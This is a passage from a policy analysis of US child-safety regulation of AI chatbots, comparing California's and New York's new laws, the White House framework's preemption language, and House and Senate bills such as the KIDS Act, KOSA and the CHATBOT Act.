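That version would have protected users under 17. Teenagers aged 13 to 16, rather than their parents, would have given consent. It would have banned targeted advertising to children and teenagers, even with consent, and given teenagers a right to have their data deleted. It would have replaced the actual knowledge test with a broader one, under which a company could have duties if the circumstances fairly implied that a user was under 17.

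The advertising ban would have made the clearest difference for the 15-year-old boy. His conversations could probably still have become training data if he agreed, and a teenager who wants to use a chatbot may click "agree" without reading the terms. He would have a more meaningful choice if the company had to ask for consent to training separately and let him keep using the chatbot if he refused.

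The broader knowledge test might have helped the 11-year-old more, because a company with months of her messages would find it harder to rely on a false birth year. EFF's objection to "should have known" tests would also apply to that test.

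## What states could still enforce, and why child-safety groups wanted more

COPPA does not protect a fifteen-year-old who uses a chatbot, and state legislatures have begun to fill the gap. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

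The White House framework can't stop states from enforcing these laws, because it has no legal force. But it asks Congress to override some of them, and its wording makes it hard to tell which.

### The exception and the override

The White House asks Congress in the framework's children's section to let states keep enforcing their "generally applicable laws protecting children". In the final section, it asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, but they could not regulate AI development, penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI.

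These passages suggest that states could probably still enforce laws that apply regardless of the technology used, and that laws written for AI would be at risk only if they impose an undue burden or do something the White House wants to forbid.

The White House doesn't define "undue burden", so courts would probably have to unless Congress did. Winters calls the standard "unworkable and ridiculous". Judges weigh burdens in other cases, such as when a state law affects interstate commerce, but the results are hard to predict.

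The phrase "including particular laws to protect children" could give states more room. It is part of the final section's exception for laws of general applicability, so it most naturally refers to examples of such laws. But a state could argue that "particular" laws are special ones that may single out AI. That reading strains the grammar, though it would support Hawley's view that the framework leaves state child-safety laws in place.

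### Four kinds of state law

States could most clearly still enforce bans on child sexual abuse material, because the White House names these bans and says they should cover AI-generated images. But applying them to AI companies could be difficult. If a man uses an image generator to make abuse images of a neighbour's child, the state can prosecute him. If it also charges the company, the company will argue that the state is penalising it for a third party's crime, contrary to another passage in the framework. The framework has no rule for deciding which passage prevails.

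General consumer-protection statutes should also survive. Eight state attorneys general relied on them when they accused OpenAI of misleading parents about safety. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes how they apply to a chatbot company that markets its product as suitable for children while concealing serious risks. It also describes product-liability claims over a dangerous design or a missing warning, which are also based on general law. But these laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, and a company that makes no promises about safety is harder to accuse of deception.

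A chatbot safety law fails the first step because it applies only to AI. The Daily Signal reported that child-safety experts feared courts would treat any state law mentioning data, AI or algorithmic systems the same way. Whether the law survived would then depend on how heavy a burden it imposed.

Readers of the framework have drawn opposite conclusions about these laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the administration as explicitly supporting state AI child-safety laws. *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026) says the framework would effectively ban state laws protecting children unless they are generally applicable. Both go further than the text, which neither protects state chatbot laws nor rules them all out.

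Age-check laws for AI may be the most confusing case. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. The White House would struggle to call age checks an undue burden in principle, since it wants Congress to require them. But it also wants a single national standard, and a company could argue that a state rule requiring more than a parent's statement conflicts with that. Laws that require age checks on app stores are easier to defend as generally applicable, because they cover other apps as well as chatbots.

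### California's SB 1119

California's new law defines companion chatbots by what they can do rather than by how companies market them. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer-service bots, certain video-game characters, stand-alone voice assistants and chatbots that employers provide only to their staff.

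The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), defines a child as anyone under 18. A company that checks ages must first use the age signal that California's operating-system law will require phones to provide. That signal may be based only on a birth date typed by a parent. If the signal can't establish the user's age, which will often be the case in a web browser, the company must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law allow face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but don't accept a user's own statement of their age. The same chatbot might therefore accept a birth date typed by a parent in its app but ask for a selfie on its website.

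A company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. These include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory switched off. The company may not change these defaults for anyone unless it actually knows that the person isn't a child, so an adult who wanted to chat for three hours would still have to prove their age.

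Only a parent can change the defaults on a chatbot that admits children, and only through a linked account. A 17-year-old whose parents won't take part is limited to two hours a day until she turns 18. Parents must also be able to block all access for a child under 16.

Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, engaging with sexual material, simulating romantic interest and claiming to be conscious. A chatbot also shouldn't discourage a child from taking breaks, present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

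Under California's rules, a company that concludes a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not choose the parent if the alert could put the child at risk of serious harm. The federal CHATBOT Act has no such exception in its rules on family accounts. California's rules also require a company to notify a parent "if practicable" once it knows from the conversations that a child has seriously harmed herself, and that requirement has no exception for a dangerous parent.

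The law also limits what companies can do with children's conversations. They may use personal information only as needed to provide the service, keep users safe or comply with the law. Unlike COPPA, the limit protects teenagers and applies to a company's own uses of the data as well as disclosures. It probably restricts training on children's chats, although a company could argue that training is part of maintaining its product.

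Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. From then on, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. The first independent audits of existing chatbots are due by 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left memory switched on for 10,000 children, its maximum penalty would be $50 million. Families can also sue over actual harm caused by a breach of the main safety requirements. A claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000. Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" to children, but the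 legislature removed both.

### New York's S9051B

New York banned features instead of requiring a long list of safety procedures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about nine weeks to prepare.

The law's coverage is also wider. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to generative AI that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The chatbot doesn't have to be able to meet users' social needs, so ChatGPT is clearly covered. Bots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt if they can't respond on other subjects. An AI tutor that also discusses a pupil's weekend would probably not be exempt.

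The law lists 12 "unsafe" features. Some are close to what the White House wants to prevent, such as sexually explicit replies and replies that promote suicide or self-harm. Others concern how a chatbot relates to its user. It may not suggest that it is human, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, or present replies as its own opinions. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

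The memory rule is particularly strict. A chatbot may not use personal matters that the user raised in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. If a fifteen-year-old mentions her parents' divorce on Monday, the chatbot can't bring it up in a new conversation on Tuesday, even if she would find that helpful. A California parent could switch memory back on, but New York's law doesn't let parents override the rule.

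A company may offer these features only if the user is not a known minor and it has used an approved method to determine this. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows is under 18, but the second condition means that a company can't avoid the restrictions by not checking ages. It must give the restricted version to anyone who hasn't passed an age check. An adult can therefore use a chatbot without proving their age, but not one that remembers earlier conversations.

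New York will use the age-check methods allowed under its law on addictive social media feeds. If the rules under that law aren't ready, a company must choose a reasonable method that is hard to get around. It can take users' word that they are minors, but not that they are adults. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either not require government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete age-check data immediately unless another law requires it to keep it.

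Parental attestation would be of little use here because it usually establishes that someone is a child, and a company needs evidence that someone is an adult.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't give families a right to sue. It also doesn't specify whether 50 forbidden replies to one child count as one violation or 50, which could matter more than the maximum penalty.

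LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who thinks it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, California requires companies to prevent "excessive" praise that is out of proportion to the context, whereas New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without any threshold. A chatbot that tells a twelve-year-old her poem is lovely might break New York's law but not California's.

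### How the two laws would fare

Neither law is generally applicable, so both would have to survive the "undue burdens" test. The crisis referrals and restrictions on sexual material have the best chance, because the White House asks Congress to require features that reduce the same risks. New York's bans on flattery and opinions are more vulnerable. The White House addressed its warning about "ambiguous standards" to Congress, but a court might use it to help decide which state rules are too burdensome.

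An AI company could object to California's risk assessment by arguing that testing a product before release is part of developing it, and the White House wants to bar states from regulating AI development. California could reply that it regulates chatbots offered to the public, not the training of the models behind them. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be hard to maintain if retraining the model were the only way to fix a risk.

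California's time limits could conflict with the proposal to protect the use of AI for lawful activities. A sixteen-year-old may lawfully discuss novels with a friend for three hours, but California would require a parent's consent for her to do the same with a chatbot. A court would have to decide whether that burden is undue for a child.

### The White House and Utah's bill

Child-safety groups were already suspicious of the administration's promises when the framework appeared, mainly because of a dispute over a Utah bill a month earlier. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required companies developing the most advanced AI to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. The White House spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

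On 12 February 2026, in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), the White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when asked (KUER, 2026). A source told Axios that the White House had not proposed changes that would make the bill acceptable.

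The bill had failed by early March. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that week objecting to the pressure on Utah and other states.

An unnamed White House official said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the White House had never told a state it couldn't enact child-safety protections. This may be true in a narrow sense, since HB 286 also included provisions on other risks from advanced AI. But if the administration had objected only to those provisions, it could have asked Fiefia to remove them and keep the child-protection plans.

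The pressure seemed to break a promise not to use the new powers against child-safety rules. Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) argued that Sacks and the wording of the December order had both ruled this out, and accused the White House of having "abruptly reneged" on a compromise with Republican states. But the order promised less than many people thought. Stanford CIS (2025), Stanford Law School's internet research centre, pointed out that its child-safety exception formally limits only the recommendation to Congress. National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* gave its supporters the same warning.

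Other parts of the order (Federal Register, 2025) have no exception for child safety. These include the section on the attorney general's task force for challenging state AI laws, and the section under which the commerce secretary must withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. A state could therefore be sued or lose funding over a children's chatbot law that the two advisers had to exempt in their recommendation.

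In Florida, the speaker of the state House refused to take up an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. In April, after the framework's release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported similar pressure over bills in Nebraska and Tennessee. Sources familiar with the talks described an effort to have the bills weakened or abandoned.

The pressure didn't stop every state law on children and AI. A Tennessee bill requiring child-safety plans passed the state House and then failed, but the state enacted two other chatbot laws in 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. Nebraska also enacted chatbot rules. The White House may have been more worried about laws that make AI developers publish safety plans than about rules for how chatbots interact with children. The evidence for this is thin, because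 most accounts come from unnamed sources and state bills often fail for other reasons.

### Companies and the drafting of state laws

Technology companies have also influenced state laws by helping to draft them, as McQue reported of Google. If companies win the exemptions they want, a state may keep its power to regulate chatbots but pass a law that exempts the ones most children use.

Small differences in wording can have a similar effect. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar chatbot bills in six states. Hawaii's bill applied its disclosure rules for children only when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's applied only to "an account holder who is a minor". Some safety advocates objected that a company could avoid these duties when a child used a chatbot without an account, even if the child's age was fairly obvious.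 New York's final law prevents this by restricting the chatbot until the company establishes that the user is an adult.

### The Alliance for a Better Future

The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative, family-focused coalition, launched on 23 March 2026, three days after the framework's release. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said it would fight technology companies that wanted to write the rules in Washington "while eliminating state protections", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

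Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, chairs the coalition's policy council. Its members come from nine organisations, among them the American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The Heritage Foundation is not a member, although Macias (2026), in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, listed it as one. The Daily Signal made the same statement in its own coverage and corrected it.

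The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on advertising, public education and lobbying. One opponent, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had $100 million. Another, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend the same amount to oppose AI regulation.

A poll by OnMessage Public Strategies, which the Alliance released at its launch, found that 83% of voters were concerned about AI development and 81% supported government guardrails (Mitchell, 2026, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*). In a poll by the same firm, 77% preferred a candidate who would protect minors to one who wanted no restrictions on AI. Few politicians campaign for no restrictions at all, so that comparison makes the Alliance's position look more popular than a more realistic one would. The results also don't show who voters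 want to make the rules, because a voter who wants guardrails could be satisfied with either state or federal ones.

Mitchell reported at the time that the framework "didn't go far enough for many child safety advocates". The Alliance responded more warmly. Kelly called the framework "an excellent start" and said the group was "pleased to see protections like age verification", according to Mitchell (2026), in *‘The Framework Is Everything’*. "Age verification" is a generous description, because a parent's statement could satisfy the White House's wording.

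Alongside her praise, Kelly demanded that the final legislation include Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and Hawley's GUARD Act, both much more specific than the White House's proposals. By early April, the Alliance had held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill. It probably had more to gain from shaping a bill than from denouncing a four-page outline. It took a similar tone in June, saying it was "glad to see Congress working seriously" on the House's KIDS Act (Alliance for a Better Future, 2026).

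### The critics and a conditional supporter

Daniel Cochrane, a technology policy expert at the Heritage Foundation, told The Daily Signal that states were still the public's "first and best line of defense" against large technology companies. He feared that preemption would stop them from dealing with harms to children. This objection is stronger than a complaint that the federal protections are too weak, because even a good federal law could become outdated while states were unable to respond.

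The privacy group EPIC noted that the exceptions don't mention the state privacy and AI laws that legislatures are passing in response to new risks. A state could still enforce a fraud statute from the 1970s against a chatbot company, but might be unable to enforce a law it passed last year after a child's death. EPIC also called the framework's child-safety proposals "unclear and inadequate".

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules. The day the framework was released, he called it "Mad Max for the AI industry", according to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. He later criticized it in more detail, first for lacking a duty of care, which he considers the heart of the Kids Online Safety Act. Dozens of advocacy groups had opposed a House version of that bill that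 dropped the duty.

Carson argues that the framework would let a state punish someone who shared child abuse images but wouldn't let it check whether a company had trained its model on such images. He compares this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the plane beforehand.

Carson's claim about training data is well supported, because the White House says plainly that states should not regulate AI development. His claim that states could not require any safety tests before release is weaker, because a state that tested a finished chatbot for harmful replies to children could argue that it was regulating a consumer product. The framework leaves Congress free to require such tests nationally, but it doesn't ask for them, and Carson thinks Congress is unlikely to act.

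The American Principles Project, a member of the Alliance, was much more favourable. Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser there, called the children's section "a bold commitment to protecting kids online" and read its age-assurance sentence as "a federal age verification law". Sacks shared a post in which Schweppe interpreted it the same way. This suggests Sacks wanted the group's support, but it doesn't change what the White House asked Congress to do.

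Schweppe's support was conditional. He wanted age checks on pornography sites and at app stores, some help for parents, and protection for children from chatbots. He argued for a single federal standard, citing the OnMessage finding that 81% of voters wanted guardrails. The Alliance had released the same figure while campaigning to preserve state protections.

Nathan Leamer, a supporter of looser AI rules who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, said child-safety provisions were the only way to get family groups to accept preemption. The value of such a deal to groups like Schweppe's would depend on how strong those provisions were. For Cochrane, it would also depend on whether states could add to them later.

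### Minors, addictive design and Section 230

Child-safety advocates wanted Congress to define a minor as anyone under 18, as Blackburn's proposal and the California and New York laws already do. If Congress set the cutoff at 13 and also preempted state chatbot laws, teenagers in those states could have less protection than they do now.

The advocates also wanted Congress to address design that keeps children online. Blackburn's proposal would limit features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and rewards for spending time on a platform. Those examples come from social media. A chatbot can hold a child's attention in other ways, such as flattering her or asking a new question whenever she tries to leave. California addresses this directly with a rule against discouraging breaks. The White House's list includes screen-time controls for parents but no request that companies make their products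 less absorbing.

Their third request was for Congress to change the immunity platforms have under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects them from liability for what their users post. The advocates noted that the Take It Down Act's criminal provision on intimate images applies to individuals, not to the platforms used to create the images. The framework doesn't mention platforms' immunity.

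Section 230 may matter less for chatbots than for social media. A social network can say that another user wrote a harmful post, but that defence is weaker for a chatbot company because its own software wrote the reply. It would still help families if Congress said clearly that Section 230's immunity doesn't cover a chatbot's replies. Otherwise, they could spend months arguing about it before a court considered what had happened to their child.

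### "Not a 50-state patchwork"

Kratsios answered demands for state power by saying that "we need one national AI framework, not a 50-state patchwork". Large companies can hire lawyers in every state, but a start-up with six employees might have to choose between following the strictest rule and leaving some states.

The California and New York laws show that the problem is real but easy to exaggerate. A chatbot company has to learn two definitions, two sets of banned behaviour and two systems of penalties, but the laws' main requirements don't contradict each other. A company could follow both New York's stricter rules on memory and flattery and California's time limits, and offer the same restricted version to minors in both states. It would then have to either give children elsewhere that more limited product or maintain separate versions.

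In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI (a separate group from the Alliance for a Better Future) argues that a patchwork of fifty systems is unlikely and that a few active states are more likely to create a "de-facto national standard". Its best example is Illinois building on California's and New York's laws for developers of advanced AI, which is outside child safety. Chatbot laws haven't converged as clearly, since California and New York chose quite different approaches within seven weeks of each other.

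State rules on age checks are already converging somewhat. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado and California. If they are right, a small company could buy one age-check system for both states, though it would still need to confirm that New York accepted it.

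## How the proposals were turned into bills

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the White House's recommendations on children and AI. The House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, a large package of online-safety measures, and a Senate committee had approved four bills of its own, but the two chambers had not agreed on a common text. The KIDS Act leaves out the framework's best-known proposal, age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use.

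### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a rival plan, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House released its framework. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the act as a way to write Trump's December executive order into law. The act is nearly 300 pages long, compared with the framework's four, but it is a discussion draft, which a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing a bill.

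Both plans would replace some state AI laws with a federal standard. They differ most on liability. The White House warned Congress against too much liability, whereas Blackburn would impose a duty of care on AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). She would also repeal platforms' immunity under Section 230 two years after enactment.

Blackburn included two existing bills on protecting children, which Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) summarises. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. The GUARD Act would require age verification for AI chatbots and create criminal and civil penalties for companies that endanger minors. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with a ban on offering AI companions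 to minors. The White House did not ask for a ban or criminal penalties.

Blackburn's draft would also leave states more room to regulate. Its KOSA section displaces only state laws that conflict with it and lets states pass stricter ones. Elsewhere in the draft, a general savings clause (a provision listing state laws that a federal statute does not override) might preserve many generally applicable laws on consumer protection and transparency. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* therefore advises companies not to assume they can drop their state compliance programmes.

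The draft is much closer than the framework to what the Alliance for a Better Future wanted, because the group had asked for both KOSA and the GUARD Act. But the draft's length and its repeal of Section 230 gave many more companies a reason to oppose it.

### How the KIDS Act passed the House

The KIDS Act began as a Republican bill. In March 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that Democrats objected to the bill's limits on state laws and its lack of a duty of care.

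On 22 June, the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, announced a compromise. They added privacy protections for children and teenagers and a register of data brokers, and they agreed to let states pass stricter laws. On 29 June, the House passed the bill by 267 votes to 117. House leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, a threshold the bill cleared by 11 votes.

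The text changed again three days before the vote. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the new version no longer required verifiable parental consent for the bill's safeguards and parental tools. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that lawmakers hadn't had enough time to study the bill.

After this change, the bill's final text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), requires a social media platform to offer tools to a minor's parent and tell the parent about them. "Parent" means an adult with the legal right to make decisions for the child, but the section on tools includes no method for checking that an adult qualifies. An older brother could therefore pose as a parent, as he can on a phone. The benefit is that a mother can limit her daughter's screen time without first sending the platform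 her passport.

The House dropped the verifiable consent requirement for settings but kept it in the bill's privacy title, which requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting data from a child under 14.

### The main bills compared

The table compares the framework with the House bill and the main Senate proposals.

| Subject | White House framework | KIDS Act, as the House passed it | Senate bills and drafts |
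|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Required for AI services that minors are likely to use | Required only for websites with a large share of pornography | Required for AI companions under the GUARD Act |
| Parental controls | Tools for privacy, screen time, content and accounts | Required for social media and online games, but not chatbots | Family accounts for chatbots under the CHATBOT Act |
| Safety features | Features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm | Crisis-line referrals, break reminders and policies on sexual exploitation | Reasonable care in the design of social media under KOSA |
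| Privacy | Affirm that existing law covers AI | Extend the law to everyone under 18 | A separate extension, which the Senate has passed |
| Liability | Avoid open-ended liability | Enforcement by the FTC and states, with no new right for families to sue | Duties of care, and repeal of Section 230 in Blackburn's draft |
| State law | Override burdensome AI laws but keep general child-protection laws | Keep stricter state laws | Stricter laws allowed under KOSA in Blackburn's draft; a three-year block in the June talks |

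### Age assurance

The KIDS Act requires age checks only on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. This part of the bill, the SCREEN Act, resembles the Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. A website may choose its own method, but can't simply accept a visitor's claim to be an adult. The bill doesn't require anyone to submit a government identity document.

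The accuracy standard is low. A method has to determine whether it is "more likely than not" that a user is a minor. A face scan with a threshold of 18 would arguably qualify, though it would classify many 17-year-olds as adults.

This title would cover few chatbots, because the bill defines sexual material as pictures, films and other "visual" depictions. It would not require a companion chatbot to check a fourteen-year-old's age before writing her explicit stories.

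The House deliberately avoided requiring age checks for chatbots and social media. The privacy provisions repeat KOSA's disclaimer about age verification, and a clause covering the whole act says that companies don't have to collect any age information they don't already collect in the normal course of business. Read literally, that clause conflicts with the SCREEN Act, but a court would probably give priority to the SCREEN Act's more specific rule on pornography.

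The framework uses the phrase "likely to be accessed by minors" to define which services must check ages. The KIDS Act uses the same phrase in an audit requirement, under which independent auditors must assess each year how far a social media platform meets that description. Their findings don't trigger a duty to check anyone's age.

The bill's "should have known" test may still lead chatbot companies to estimate ages, as EFF warned. Its sections on market research and data brokers use a narrower test of actual knowledge or "willful disregard". Under that test, a regulator would probably have to show that the company suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

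### Parental controls

The KIDS Act's chatbot title does not require parental controls, although Roll Call reported that the bill would require them for AI chatbots. The bill's main parental tools apply to platforms whose primary purpose is sharing users' own content and whose users can search for and follow one another. A stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT would probably not meet that definition.

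On the platforms it covers, the bill gives parents less power as children get older. The parent of a child under 13 could change privacy settings and turn off direct messages. The parent of a user aged 13 to 16 could see the privacy settings but not necessarily change them. Parents of both groups could restrict purchases and limit time, but could not shut the child out completely.

Platforms would also have to publish how many times parents used the tools each year. These counts would be far better evidence than the single figure from Snap in 2024, but they wouldn't cover ChatGPT or Gemini.

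The bill's section on voluntary best practices mentions parents limiting chatbots. A new partnership led by the Commerce Department would publish a playbook for online services, covering parental tools, age checks and other subjects. Under the bill's deadlines, the playbook could appear as late as three years after enactment, and no company would have to follow it.

The Senate's CHATBOT Act is much closer to what Kratsios described, because it would require chatbot companies to offer family accounts. If the chambers combined their bills, adding this requirement to the House text would be the easiest change, since nothing in that text conflicts with parental controls on chatbots. It would be harder to decide whether parents should be able to read a teenager's conversations, as the Senate bill allows.

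### Safety features

The KIDS Act's chatbot title, the SAFE BOTs Act, covers consumer chatbots but exempts companies whose only chat function is incidental to a service with another main purpose. A toy shop's customer-service bot would be exempt. A messaging app with a popular built-in chatbot could try to claim the same exemption, and a court would have to decide what "incidental" means.

A covered chatbot must tell a minor that it is an AI at the start of their first interaction, and again whenever the minor asks. It may not falsely claim to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist. When a minor raises suicide, the chatbot must provide details of a crisis line. It must suggest a break after three hours of continuous use.

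The three-hour rule is weaker than California's default limit of one hour per session. It also applies only to a "continuous and uninterrupted" interaction, and the bill doesn't define an interruption. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours before dinner and two hours afterwards might never see the reminder.

The bill requires companies to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on sexual exploitation, which it defines by listing federal crimes, including child sexual abuse images, trafficking and enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity. Romantic role-play between a chatbot and a fourteen-year-old doesn't clearly fit any of these crimes, although many parents would expect a chatbot safety law to address it first.

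The policies the bill requires cover sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol, but not self-harm. The bill's only specific duty on self-harm is the crisis referral, which is tied to questions about suicide. If a girl asked how to hide cuts on her arms but didn't mention suicide, her question might not trigger the referral.

The House may have been cautious partly because evidence on chatbots and mental health is limited. The bill orders the National Institutes of Health to follow minors for four years to study the effects of chatbots on loneliness, depression and self-harm. The study should provide better evidence than lawsuits or company figures, but the products will have changed several times by the time the results are published.

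### Privacy

The KIDS Act goes well beyond the White House's request to affirm existing law. It would rewrite COPPA so that parents consent for children under 14 and teenagers aged 14 to 17 consent for themselves. Companies could no longer use personal information to target advertising at either group, even with consent. Teenagers could see, correct and delete their data.

Fifteen-year-olds, whom COPPA does not protect today, would therefore gain a good deal of protection. Eleven-year-olds would gain some too, because a chatbot company would have duties towards them if it should have known their age, whatever birth year they had entered.

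The bill's age limits are inconsistent. A seventeen-year-old is a "teen" under the privacy title but an adult under the chatbot title, which covers only minors under 17. A chatbot company would need her consent to collect her data but wouldn't have to give her a crisis line.

The privacy title doesn't mention training AI models, although the White House singled that out. It may restrict training indirectly, because a company could keep a minor's data only as long as reasonably necessary to provide a service the minor requested, and few minors ask for their data to be used to improve a chatbot's next version. But the bill also lets companies collect data in ways consistent with the "context" of the service, and an AI company would argue that people expect chatbots to learn from conversations.

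The Senate had approved its own COPPA 2.0 by March 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) explains that the Senate bill's knowledge test covers facts "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". An earlier House bill would have kept the actual-knowledge test for smaller companies. The version the House passed applies a single "should have known" test to all companies, so the two chambers' privacy bills now seem fairly close.

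### Liability and state law

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the KIDS Act. Families couldn't sue under it, which limits the new liability much as the White House wanted. But the bill wouldn't restrict the lawsuits that worry AI companies most, because it preserves state law on contracts, product liability and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). It also wouldn't change Section 230.

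Cantwell argued that the House bill would let social media companies get existing cases thrown out of court, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that it would shield them. Cantwell's claim is hard to support because the bill has a clause preserving state tort law. Pallone also told the House that he intended lawsuits based on a duty of care to continue, and judges sometimes consult such statements when a law's text is unclear. A defendant might still tell a jury that Congress had considered a duty of care and rejected it.

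The KIDS Act differs most sharply from the framework in how it treats state law. It would override a state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly allows states to give minors "greater protection". Pallone called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling". California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B should both survive, without having to pass the framework's "undue burdens" test.

This makes the KIDS Act poorly suited to Kratsios's bargain, because Congress would get its child-safety law while AI companies would still face different chatbot rules in California and New York.

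### Why the chambers disagree over a duty of care

On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee responded to the House by advancing four bills, including the Senate's KOSA and the CHATBOT Act. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

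Their main complaint is about one obligation in KOSA. The Senate version would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent and mitigate listed harms when they design features. The House version would require reasonable policies that "address" a shorter list of harms, and it states that this doesn't impose a duty of care.

If a video app kept recommending extreme diets to a fifteen-year-old who was developing an eating disorder, a regulator could argue under the Senate bill that a careful company would have designed its recommendations differently. Under the House bill, the regulator would first have to find a listed harm. The list covers threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products, and financial deception, but not eating disorders, anxiety or depression.

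Even supporters of the House bill seem to have been unclear about which harms it covers. Gus Bilirakis, who wrote its version of KOSA, told the House that the measure focused on risks including eating disorders and self-harm content, but neither is among the harms that a platform's policies must address.

Supporters of a duty of care think that policies alone won't change how companies design their products. Blackburn called the duty essential, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who sponsors KOSA with her, said the revised House bill was "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Some House Democrats who voted for the KIDS Act also wanted a duty of care. Kim Schrier, a paediatrician from Washington state, said she was still calling for one and hoped negotiations with the Senate would strengthen the bill.

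The case against the duty is mainly constitutional. A platform that could be liable for a teenager's depression has a reason to remove lawful posts about depression, including helpful ones. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, defended the protections in the House text as "built to last", unlike ones that courts would strike down immediately. An unnamed industry source told Roll Call that companies are more used to a "reasonable" standard and that courts have less experience with a duty of care.

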